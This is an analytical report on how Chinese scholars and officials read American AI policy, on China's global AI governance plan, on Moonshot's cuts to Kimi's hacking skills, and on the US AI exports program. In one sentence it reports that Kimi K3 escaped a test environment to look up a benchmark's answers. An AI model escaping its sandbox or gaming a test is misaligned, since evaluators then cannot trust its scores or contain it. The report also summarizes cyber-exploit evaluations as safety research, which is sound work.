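Some of the central press took the same approach. On July 27 the Global Times (2025) reported China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organization from an official readout that presented it as a response to the call of the Global South. Liang's (2025) August column for Xinhua, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, credited China's plan with "broad international consensus". Huang and Guo (2025) discussed American policy more directly in *Future tech competition*, published in *China Daily* on August 21. They argued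 that Washington now saw market presence, and not only technical superiority, as the key to leadership, but they began with the Ascend guidance of May rather than the July plan. These three articles are a small sample of several weeks' coverage, and a harsher editorial may have run elsewhere.

Open condemnation came from less authoritative outlets. A commentary reposted on Dzwww, a news portal in Shandong province, called the American plan "irresponsible zero-sum" and contrasted it with China's. A commentary on the China Diplomacy website, which explains Chinese foreign policy in English, also used the term "zero-sum" and said Washington rallies its allies by dividing AI systems into "techno-democratic" and "authoritarian" ones.

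The zero-sum charge is about half right. The White House treats leadership in AI as something only one side can have, and compares the contest to the space race. It sees the benefits as shareable, since it expects new drugs, materials and scientific discoveries and offers American AI to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. But it proposes no talks with China on the dangers of AI, and what it offers its friends is mostly commercial. Western analysts made much the same complaint. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) observed that the plan does not call for global cooperation on AI safety or security. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* noted that the plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into compliance.

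The complaint about "techno-democratic" labels fits Biden's policy better than Trump's. The Trump White House wants to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies, but a country does not have to be a democracy to buy American AI.

### Xiao Qian and the "tech right"

Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote an essay in September 2025 on the reasons for Trump's AI policy. Xiao argues that Trump, like Biden, regards AI as vital to national security and economic competitiveness and wants the United States to keep its lead, but differs from Biden in how he plans to do so.

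The continuity between Biden's and Trump's AI policies extends further than Xiao suggests. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) points out that both administrations promoted data centers on federal land, supported a public pool of computing power for researchers and tightened enforcement of chip controls. They differed most on risk. Trump dropped Biden's requirement that developers of large, high-risk models test them for dangers and report to the government.

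Xiao starts the account of Trump's methods with deregulation. The administration believes that regulatory costs and delays hold the country back, so it removes federal rules and uses funding to discourage state ones. Xiao writes that the plan links federal funds "directly" to how lenient a state's regulation is, which slightly overstates the link. The White House tells agencies with discretionary AI funding to "consider" a state's regulatory climate, within existing law, and says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. In December 2025 Trump brought policy closer to Xiao's description by ordering a federal review of state AI laws and allowing the Commerce Department to suspend funds to states that failed it.

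Xiao sees all this as a shift to "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should be free to release a technology without first showing a regulator that it is safe. The phrase does not appear in the plan, and while it fairly describes the section on red tape, it describes some other sections poorly. The White House wants to require every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. It also recommends testing whether the most advanced models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and funding research on how to understand and control AI systems. Xiao leaves out all of these measures, which makes the plan seem to do less about safety than it does.

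The second part of the strategy is to build energy infrastructure and data centers, without which, Xiao argues, American ambitions would remain "largely aspirational". The administration has therefore simplified environmental reviews, opened federal land to construction and ordered an expansion of nuclear power meant to quadruple output within 25 years. Xiao also cites Stargate, a $500 billion data center project announced in January 2025, as an example of state-led industrial policy combined with private investment, although the project belongs mainly to technology companies. The essay quotes the administration as wanting to build at "wartime speed", another phrase that does not appear in the plan, although "Build, Baby, Build!" does.

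Xiao describes a drive to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States through tariffs and pressure on companies. The main example is a 100 percent tariff on imported chips, which Trump announced in August. Texas Instruments had pledged $60 billion for seven American factories in June, and Nvidia had promised $500 billion of AI infrastructure over four years in April. Most of this is not in the plan, whose short section on chipmaking is mainly about getting better returns from existing subsidies. Xiao is describing Trump's AI policy as a whole, with the plan as its centerpiece.

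Xiao sees the "tech right" behind the policy. This movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors favors free markets, deregulation and libertarian social views and opposes what it calls "woke culture". People from the tech industry hold important posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, played a central part in drafting the plan, and Michael Kratsios came from the AI company Scale AI to run the White House science office. (Xiao calls Kratsios Scale AI's chief executive, but he was a managing director.) Xiao also argues that the plan's content matches the movement's beliefs in permissionless innovation, "anti-woke AI" and a "pro-capital" culture of innovation.

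Other Chinese scholars have also written about the tech industry's influence on US policy. On August 1, Han Liqun of CICIR argued on China-US Focus that technology and capital were moving from lobbying Washington to reshaping it. A 2026 article by Zhang Chengxin in a Chinese international relations journal is about the tech right's effect on Trump's AI policy.

The evidence on "woke AI" is strong, since one of the orders uses the term in its title, and the evidence on deregulation is good. But libertarians do not usually want the government to tax imported chips, push companies to move their factories or tell foreign firms what they may sell to China. Xiao's own account of the chip policy fits economic nationalism better. The Diplomat notes that the plan avoids the question of bringing in foreign AI talent, on which Trump's supporters in the technology industry disagree with the rest of his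 base. The tech right would probably have included visas for engineers if it had written the policy alone.

Strangely, Xiao never mentions China in the essay. He says almost nothing about exports except that one of the three orders concerns them. He also skips the plan's third part, on international diplomacy and security, which matters most to Beijing because it includes the chip controls and the campaign against Chinese influence. The essay ends with a diagnosis of the tech right and draws no conclusion for China or global governance.

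Xiao has drawn such conclusions elsewhere. In April 2025, according to summaries on China-US Focus, Xiao argued that the two countries must work together to help developing countries build AI capacity. In March 2026, Xiao expressed a more modest hope, writing that China and the United States might find it difficult to become partners in AI but shared a responsibility not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk". Two months later, in *Beyond the AI Race Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty*, Xiao (2026) observed that the language of a race had become a defining feature of how the two countries talk about AI. Xiao therefore had views to offer in September 2025 but may have omitted them, judging that American readers would more easily accept a diagnosis of their own politics without Chinese demands.

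### From technology to power

Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) offer a blunter reading in a Chinese-language journal article whose title translates as *From Technology to Power*. They argue that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a tool, while disagreeing over how much to promote and regulate it as a technology. In Trump's second term, they write, AI has become a component of national power in its own right, an expression of Trump's personal power, and a goal of domestic and foreign policy.

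The plan supports the first claim well. The White House says AI could reshape the global balance of power and links the size of a country's AI ecosystem to military benefits. The claim about personal power is weaker. Cai and Wang point to Trump's repeal of Biden's rules, but new presidents routinely repeal their predecessors' rules. Their point that Trump chooses officials for loyalty is more relevant, though it applies to every field of policy. The Diplomat offers a better example from the plan itself, which repeatedly praises Trump's vision and accomplishments in a way that resembles the references to Xi Jinping in Chinese policy documents.

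Xiao sees businesspeople shaping the state, but Cai and Wang think Trump has enlisted AI companies to carry out national strategy, whereas Biden treated them mainly as something to regulate. They accept that the companies also have influence, and mention that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among those who sent the White House 10,068 comments before it wrote the plan. Their strongest example is from March 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, objected to military use of its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Defense Department responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk". This suggests that the AI industry has not captured the government, although Anthropic is not a typical member of the tech right.

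One weakness of the power theory is that it can explain almost anything. Cai and Wang say that Trump is accelerating AI without a safety floor. They also report that in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unusual skill at cyberattacks, the administration was considering a government review of new models. They reconcile the two by arguing that Trump frees companies when their technology adds to his power and restrains them when it threatens his power. That may be right, but worry about cyberattacks would have led to the same review. Their claim about a missing safety floor also conflicts with the July 2025 plan, which recommended testing models for national security risks.

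If Xiao is right, Beijing could see American AI policy change when the tech right loses influence, but if Cai and Wang are right, new advisers would make little difference to the contest with China. So far, each explanation seems to fit a different part of the policy. Controls on chips for China have lasted through administrations of both parties, but the government's attitude to regulating AI at home changed as soon as Trump took office.

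Cai and Wang are most persuasive on the plan's foreign policy. They argue that Trump, unlike Biden, does not sort countries by whether they are democracies. A country can become a "trusted partner" if it adopts American AI and obeys American export controls. Once it has installed the chips and data centers, they are hard to replace, and the country loses influence over standards and data. Cai and Wang expect the world to divide into parallel AI systems that work badly together.

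The plan bears out much of this. Under the plan, export deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Allies should adopt American export controls and not "backfill", meaning that their companies should not sell China what American companies are barred from selling. If allies do backfill, the White House suggests using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. This passage is the best evidence in the plan for the charge of hegemonism. Washington has a practical reason for the threat, because controls fail if Dutch or Japanese suppliers replace American ones, but it is still coercive.

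The loss of independence is less certain, because a country with enough money or bargaining power may buy from both sides. The White House makes the same argument about its rivals, saying that American exports will stop them from making US allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". Both governments apparently believe that AI exports create dependence, but each mentions this only about the other's exports.

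A scholar published by Fudan University thinks Washington has moved on from keeping key technologies out of China's hands and now competes for "dominance over the global AI ecosystem". Washington plainly has the second aim, but it still pursues the first, since the White House also called for new controls on chipmaking machine components, many of which had been uncontrolled.

Cai and Wang conclude that China should keep building its own technology, take a leading part in global AI governance, cooperate with developing countries on technology and standards, and follow a path different from American "technological hegemonism". Officials had condemned the chip guidance of May 2025, while scholars had mostly explained it. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, the foreign ministry avoided the vocabulary of hegemony. Two university scholars used it the following year in an academic journal,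 where it would not disturb trade talks.

### Admiration and imitation

Chinese commentators offered little open praise. Xiao describes the energy and data center program without criticism. Cai and Wang give a detailed and rather respectful account of how Washington coordinates its departments, trains workers and offers funding to AI coordination centers in the states, which can each receive up to $1 million a year under a program launched in March 2026. They do not recommend copying any of these policies. Their advice to work with developing countries on standards resembles the American export strategy, but China was already pursuing such cooperation before the plan appeared.

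Some scholars stressed the contrast with the American plan. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025) presents China as measuring progress by how widely AI is used across society rather than by frontier breakthroughs. This overstates the difference, because the White House also identifies slow adoption as the bottleneck and wants a "try-first" culture in American industry, as Xiao had noted a month before Wu's article.

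About five weeks after the American plan, China's State Council issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan aims for 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Irene Zhang's *China's New AI Plan* (2025). Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft it, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk", which is close to Sacks's own view. But five weeks is too short for Beijing to have copied the Americans, because the plan probably drew on much of the Chinese bureaucracy.

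There is better evidence that the United States borrowed from China. The Diplomat compares the American plan with China's national AI strategy of 2017, which also tried to secure the whole supply chain and push AI into every industry and level of government. It attributes the White House's new support for open models to the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. The plan's remark about electricity is a rare case of the White House citing China as an example to follow.

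Just Security, an American law and policy journal, concludes that the two strategies are converging despite their rhetoric, because both governments promote adoption, exports and open models while trying to manage risks without slowing development. The governments still describe the purpose of their strategies differently. Zhang counts 24 uses of "national security" in the American plan and one in the Chinese AI+ plan, which does not mention the military. As Zhang cautions, China's armed forces almost certainly have plans for AI, but the State Council did not include them in a document about the economy.

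## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and its claim to be the responsible power

On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the Chinese government sponsors. Li proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, and the conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, thought the timing might be a coincidence, while Graham Brookie, one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, was sure it was not. A conference with more than 1,000 delegates from over 40 countries takes longer than three days to organize, so the Chinese plan was probably nearly finished before the American one came out. The Chinese plan makes more sense as a response to the chip controls and American policy in general than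 to that one document.

### Li Qiang's speech and the thirteen points

Li spoke of machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He said that global AI governance was fragmented and that countries urgently needed to agree on how to balance development and security. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, lists his three suggestions: spread the benefits of AI to everyone, cooperate more on innovation, and govern the technology together.

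Li did not name the United States, but *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reported that he feared a small group of nations and firms would keep AI to themselves as an "exclusive game", and that he complained of a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent. The Taipei Times (2025) quoted him on "technological monopolies, controls and blockage". Li presented the chip shortage as a problem for the whole world, but many poor countries are short of chips because they cannot afford them, while China is short largely because American law forbids the sale of the best ones.

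The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2025, has thirteen points, most of them about spreading AI. It calls on governments and companies to build data centers and clean power, bring AI into farming, factories, hospitals and schools, pool high-quality data, support open-source software and save energy. Under the plan, public agencies should be among the first users, and rich countries with advanced AI should help poorer ones with joint laboratories, training and infrastructure. The remaining points cover technical standards, safety, the role of the United Nations, and forums where companies and researchers from different countries can meet.

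Only point 10 of the Action Plan is mainly about safety. It recommends timely risk assessments, stricter treatment of riskier systems, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, and research to make models easier to interpret. These measures are sensible, but the plan sets no deadlines for them, names no agency to carry them out, and does not specify which risks they should address.

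The plan is not binding. Just Security points out that the conference issued it, not the Chinese government directly. In *A new paradigm*, a commentary for *China Daily*'s website, Liu (2025) called it a joint initiative of China and "global partners", but the plan has no signatories and names no partners.

Several passages answer American policy without mentioning it:

| Passage in the plan | American policy it answers |
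|---|---|
| Countries should "reduce and remove technology barriers" (point 2) | Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools |
| Developing countries should build AI "in line with their national conditions" (point 4) | Sales of complete American AI systems on American security terms |
| Non-sensitive technology should flow openly (point 5) | Export controls again, and limits on exchange |
| Countries should work through international standards bodies (point 8) | The White House's aim of countering Chinese influence in such bodies |
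| They should "take the U.N. as the main channel" (point 11) | An AI alliance led by Washington |

The language is much gentler than in the ministries' statements of May 2025, and the word "hegemonism" does not appear. The call for openness in point 5 also has an escape clause. Any government that restricts exports will say it restricts only sensitive ones, so American officials could accept the point as written and change nothing, as could China, which has its own controls on gallium and germanium. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu was blunter at a later meeting of the conference, where he warned against "unilateralism and protectionism".

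### The World AI Cooperation Organization

For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join the organization Li had proposed, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Then, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no power to inspect AI developers or set binding rules for them.

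The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Indonesia and Pakistan, and most of the others are in Africa and Asia. Reports of the signing list no member of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

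Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6. Three days later, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organization now had 38 founding members. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo also promised to work toward getting the organization running, with a focus on practical help for the Global South. In November 2026 the organization had a treaty, a host city and a growing list of members, but it had not yet done any work that could be judged.

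Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China is cautious about its prospects. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Schaefer writes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been especially successful. Schaefer considers this offer more attractive than most because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. Still, Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it has real support. The nine additions between July and November are some progress, but the known ones do little to broaden the range.

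Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council sees an irony in the project. In the 2000s, China and other large developing countries objected to ICANN, the California body that manages internet domain names, because they feared American control. Ray thinks Beijing may now want an ICANN for AI, based in China.

### The claim to stewardship

Xi Jinping made China's case himself when he opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026. China, "as a responsible major country", had always provided the world with public goods in AI, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the delegates. His speech, together with the 2025 plan, contains an argument with four premises:

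1. China wants governments to deal with AI mainly through the United Nations.
2. China shares open models and training with poorer countries.
3. China regulates AI at home.
4. China keeps AI under human control.

If all four are true, they support the conclusion that China is *a* responsible power. To show that it is *the* responsible power, Beijing also has to show that Washington does less. Xi only hinted at this comparison when he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) took as an objection to American curbs on technology.

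China benefits from these policies, as Western critics often point out, but its self-interest does not make the premises of its argument false. Self-interest matters more for predicting whether China would keep the policies if they began to harm its interests.

### The United Nations as the main channel

China's support for the UN is real. The plan backs the UN's new independent scientific panel on AI and its new global dialogue on AI governance. China also promoted a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. In September 2026 the foreign ministry said the UN remained the main channel, even as China prepared for talks with Washington. The Trump administration has been much cooler toward the UN. Mok notes that it withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, around the time it published its own AI plan.

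The new organization fits this premise less well because, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports, it sits outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. His remark was friendly, but he traced the organization to Xi rather than to any UN decision. The organization need not compete with the UN if it mostly trains engineers and shares software, but it will if it starts writing rules.

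Critics object more deeply to making AI rules through the UN. Brookie argues that China ultimately wants to replace the present order, in which companies, engineers and civic groups help make the rules, with one centered on state control. Mok expects the same of AI standards, because governments hold the votes at the UN and its telecommunication agency. Iria Puyosa, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection, adds that "secure" or "safe" data flows in Chinese documents often means flows of data that the state controls.

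The 2025 text only partly supports this. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty, and it proposes a digital order that allows for "developmental differences". But it also calls on companies, think tanks and researchers to take part, and two of the three standards bodies it names, ISO and the IEC, are not UN agencies. The critics rely less on the plan's wording than on China's record in internet governance, where it has tried for decades to give governments a larger role.

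Whether people hold state control against China depends on who they think should govern AI. Many governments in Africa and Latin America would welcome more say over AI, but Puyosa reports that digital rights groups there often oppose Chinese-style data rules because they fear surveillance by their own governments.

### Open models and training

In the July 2026 speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather warning system. These pledges are concrete enough for outsiders to check, but they are modest. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or ten per country each year if a hundred countries share them equally. On the same day, the central planning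 agency and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on data, computing power and open source, which the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarizes.

The open models are worth far more than the training. A developer in Nairobi can download a strong Chinese model, adapt it and run it without permission. But companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek built these models and released them for commercial reasons as well as any public-spirited ones. Beijing can take credit for encouraging such releases and not stopping them.

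Schaefer sees the popularity of these models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. Dependence is a real risk for countries that also buy Chinese chips and cloud services. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council mentions Huawei's "AI in a Box", a complete system for governments that often comes with financial incentives and training in Chinese approaches to governing technology. The risk is smaller for countries that use only the models, because nobody can take back a model they have already downloaded.

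The sharing is less certain to last. Schaefer says Chinese companies might close their models because training costs keep rising and more capable models are riskier to give away. Xi's speech suggested that, as of July 2026, China was not ready to abandon open source. But Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, noted press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, either for safety or to stop know-how from leaking. Sharing models does little to set China apart from the United States, since the White House has endorsed open models too.

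### Regulation at home

China has binding rules for AI products. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their public chatbots could influence opinion. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. A national safety framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers a wider range of dangers, including loss of control over AI, but it is advisory.

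These rules show that China regulates AI, but they are weaker evidence that it addresses the safety risks that worry foreign governments. The 2023 measures require AI content to uphold "core socialist values", and Just Security notes that models must refuse questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer as a service to the public in mainland China. They mainly protect Chinese users and the party's control over information, and they do little for a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group concludes in the DigiChina forum that China focuses on the safety of applications and imposes only "modest requirements" on the underlying models.

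Just Security found the American action plan of July 2025 more detailed than the Chinese one on the most serious risks. The American plan names particular dangers and assigns agencies to test for them, while the Chinese plan refers generally to "timely risk assessment." Just Security also sees the two strategies converging, including on safety. Washington had lowered the priority of safety since Biden's time while Beijing was slowly raising it, and both now put it behind economic growth. China was still well behind in absolute terms because American safety research and testing had started earlier.

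The convergence argument weakens China's claim more than the charge of state control does. Someone who prefers state control can accept that charge and still call China responsible, but convergence removes the contrast with Washington on which the claim depends. The comparison is limited, however, because it is more than a year old and sets a domestic American program beside a Chinese document for foreign readers, which was never likely to assign work to agencies.

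### Human control

Chinese policy documents have long said that AI should be "controllable". Arcesati warns that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier time when Xi spoke of loss of control as a danger of AI in particular. The 2025 plan does not use the phrase.

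She is not sure what Xi meant by it. Safety researchers usually mean that an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested something broader, preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI. Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which may show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

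Lu connects the change to China's technical progress. Officials could treat the dangers of advanced models as someone else's problem while Chinese models lagged, but Chinese models are now near the frontier. By this account, the concern may be sincere but is recent, and Lu leaves open whether action will follow. Nobody has yet shown how the Chinese state would control a misbehaving model. An early case involving a Chinese model came in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

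### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

American and British government agencies also tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, in part with a test called ExploitBench. According to NIST, the US standards institute, its 41 tasks measure how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks.

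The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the closed American models' safeguards before testing, so this finding does not show that American developers have better safeguards. But the American safeguards are on when the public uses the models, and the developers can update them. The results therefore rank the models by skill but are weaker evidence of which country's developers are more careful.

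In October 2026 Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and described how it had tried to make the model less useful to hackers. As the company scaled up training, it had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the general coding exercises.

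Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's test. The model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. The scores were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
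|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. It still gained 47.7 percentage points on Kimi K3, compared with 57.2 without the cuts, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the new hacking ability and released the rest. Much of that ability apparently comes from programming skill, which no developer of a coding model wants to remove.

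Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model with what hackers can already get. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that it says the best closed models remain ahead. The cuts to the model's hacking ability also took it from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it, so a hacker looking for the most capable open model gained less than the jump from Kimi K3 suggests. The weakness of Moonshot's standard is that it allows the company to release a more dangerous open model each time the leading closed models improve, even if defenders have not caught up.

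Moonshot's test is also easier than the government one. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but completed none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so K3.1 Pro's score of 81 percent does not mean it can break into four-fifths of real systems.

Moonshot said it would publish the weights by November 4. Once people have downloaded them, the company cannot withdraw the copies, monitor their use or add safeguards to them. Users can often train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, but the effect of removing data from its training remains after download. A determined group could still try to restore the missing skill by training the model on its own security data.

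Moonshot's decision is evidence of a responsible company more than of the responsible state China claims to be, because Moonshot explained it by its own principle and did not cite a legal requirement. The company measured a danger, reduced it somewhat even though this weakened its own model, and published the numbers. Other developers could usefully do the same. The example also shows that sharing open models can conflict with keeping AI under control, since a model that helps a developer in Nairobi also helps a criminal.

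Beijing may be starting to choose between the two. About a week before the release, it proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Officials justified the draft by citing the danger to critical infrastructure, defense industries and core government systems, a rationale similar to Washington's for its own controls. If the final rules cover general-purpose models that are good at hacking, Chinese developers may need permission for the open releases that Xi encouraged in July.

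## The American AI Exports Program and the dispute over whether China is racing too

Huang, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, and Guo, a consultant, argued in *China Daily* in August 2025 that Washington was moving from a technology blockade to "a broader plan for dominating global markets". Their main example came from Trump's visit to the Gulf that May. They cited the Nvidia chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and an American plan to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. They thought such deals tied Gulf money to American technology and discouraged investment in Chinese alternatives.

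Huang and Guo mistakenly wrote that the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law, banned chip exports to China. They also overstated how much US policy had changed, since Washington kept its chip controls. But they expected the contest to depend on who reached foreign markets first and who set the rules there, which fairly describes the purpose of the American AI Exports Program.

### How the program works

Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, invited American companies to form consortia and propose packages to sell abroad. A package covers the "full stack" of chips and data storage, models, security measures and applications. A "pre-set" consortium keeps a complete range ready for any buyer, while an "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and supplies only what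 that deal needs. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the State and Energy departments.

Yu Yudong and He Junming, two lawyers writing for a Shanghai government platform that advises companies going abroad, list the help the chosen companies can expect: direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance, diplomatic support and priority in export licensing. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, adds that officials may try to dissuade other governments from burdensome regulation.

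The two lawyers also write that Trump's order aims to lock in American technological *baquan*, the usual Chinese word for hegemony, where the English text has "dominance". A similar change in translation probably occurred in March 2026, when the Chinese edition of the Global Times cited Reuters as saying that Washington sought "global AI hegemony". American officials use "dominance" as a boast, but translating it as *baquan* makes it sound like an admission of wrongdoing.

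The program has moved slowly. The Global Times also reported that Reflection AI, an American startup backed by Nvidia, had agreed with the South Korean group Shinsegae to build a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea, which The Wall Street Journal called the administration's first AI export deal. But the two companies signed only a memorandum of understanding, two weeks before the Commerce Department began accepting proposals, so the deal cannot have come through the formal selection. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, found the program still in its "inception phase" in August 2026, a year after Trump ordered it.

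### Fudan's picture of a gatekeeper

On March 24, 2026, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a long analysis of the program. They think American strategy now combines two policies. Washington reviews who may buy advanced chips, and reviews larger purchases more strictly. It also sells packages of American chips, models and security standards through companies it has selected.

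Their account of the chip reviews comes from a draft rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security that Bloomberg disclosed on March 5. The draft measured purchases in Nvidia GB300 processors or their equivalent:

| Size of purchase | What the draft reportedly required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Limited exemption, probably with checks on the buyer |
| More than 1,000 | Approval from the US government before applying for a license |
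| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI |

Yao and Li argue that Washington would benefit from sales of every size. It could track the chips in small purchases, learn the commercial secrets of mid-sized buyers and draw in foreign capital from the largest. A data center in Europe or Southeast Asia would in practice become an American "enclave". They call the United States a "gatekeeper" that designs the chips, sets the rules and collects the rents, while everyone else uses American computing power on American terms.

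The administration had withdrawn the draft by March 13, after chipmakers' shares fell and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's position on export controls. Yao and Li report this in detail, and they argue reasonably that a withdrawn draft can still show how officials think. But their opening paragraph presents the tiered review as part of current strategy, eleven days after its withdrawal. Some of their most alarming details were not in the reported draft. They took the idea of tracking chips from a bill before Congress, and the idea that American inspectors would enter foreign data centers is their own guess at what the Commerce Department might demand.

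They have better evidence in the Gulf. According to Yao and Li, the United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over a decade. In November 2025 Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. Washington got much of what the draft rule would have demanded from the Gulf without having a rule in place. Saif Khan, a security official under Biden, feared that the draft would serve as leverage over allies rather than as a security measure. Washington clearly bargains with access to chips, but in March 2026 it had no general system for doing so.

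Yao and Li see the sales packages as a quieter way of making rules. If Washington can choose the companies that build the world's data centers, it does not need to examine every center, because those companies bring American security standards that buyers adopt along with the equipment.

The program's terms support this reading better than the withdrawn draft does. The South China Morning Post reported that participants, including subcontractors and local partners, may not come from "countries of concern" or be controlled by them. These are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. If a Chinese company controls a Malaysian data center operator, that operator cannot join an American package even in Malaysia. The terms therefore affect how businesses in third countries choose their owners and partners.

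Yao and Li go too far when they write that the program settles which companies would be "authorized" to export AI packages. The program offers selected companies extra support, and others can still export under the ordinary rules. It also lacks the focus expected of a plan to allocate the world's computing power. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* points out that Trump's order asked companies to name target countries or regions, but the later notice allows packages for any foreign market that serves the national interest. Only pre-set consortia could apply at first, and they did not have to name a buyer.

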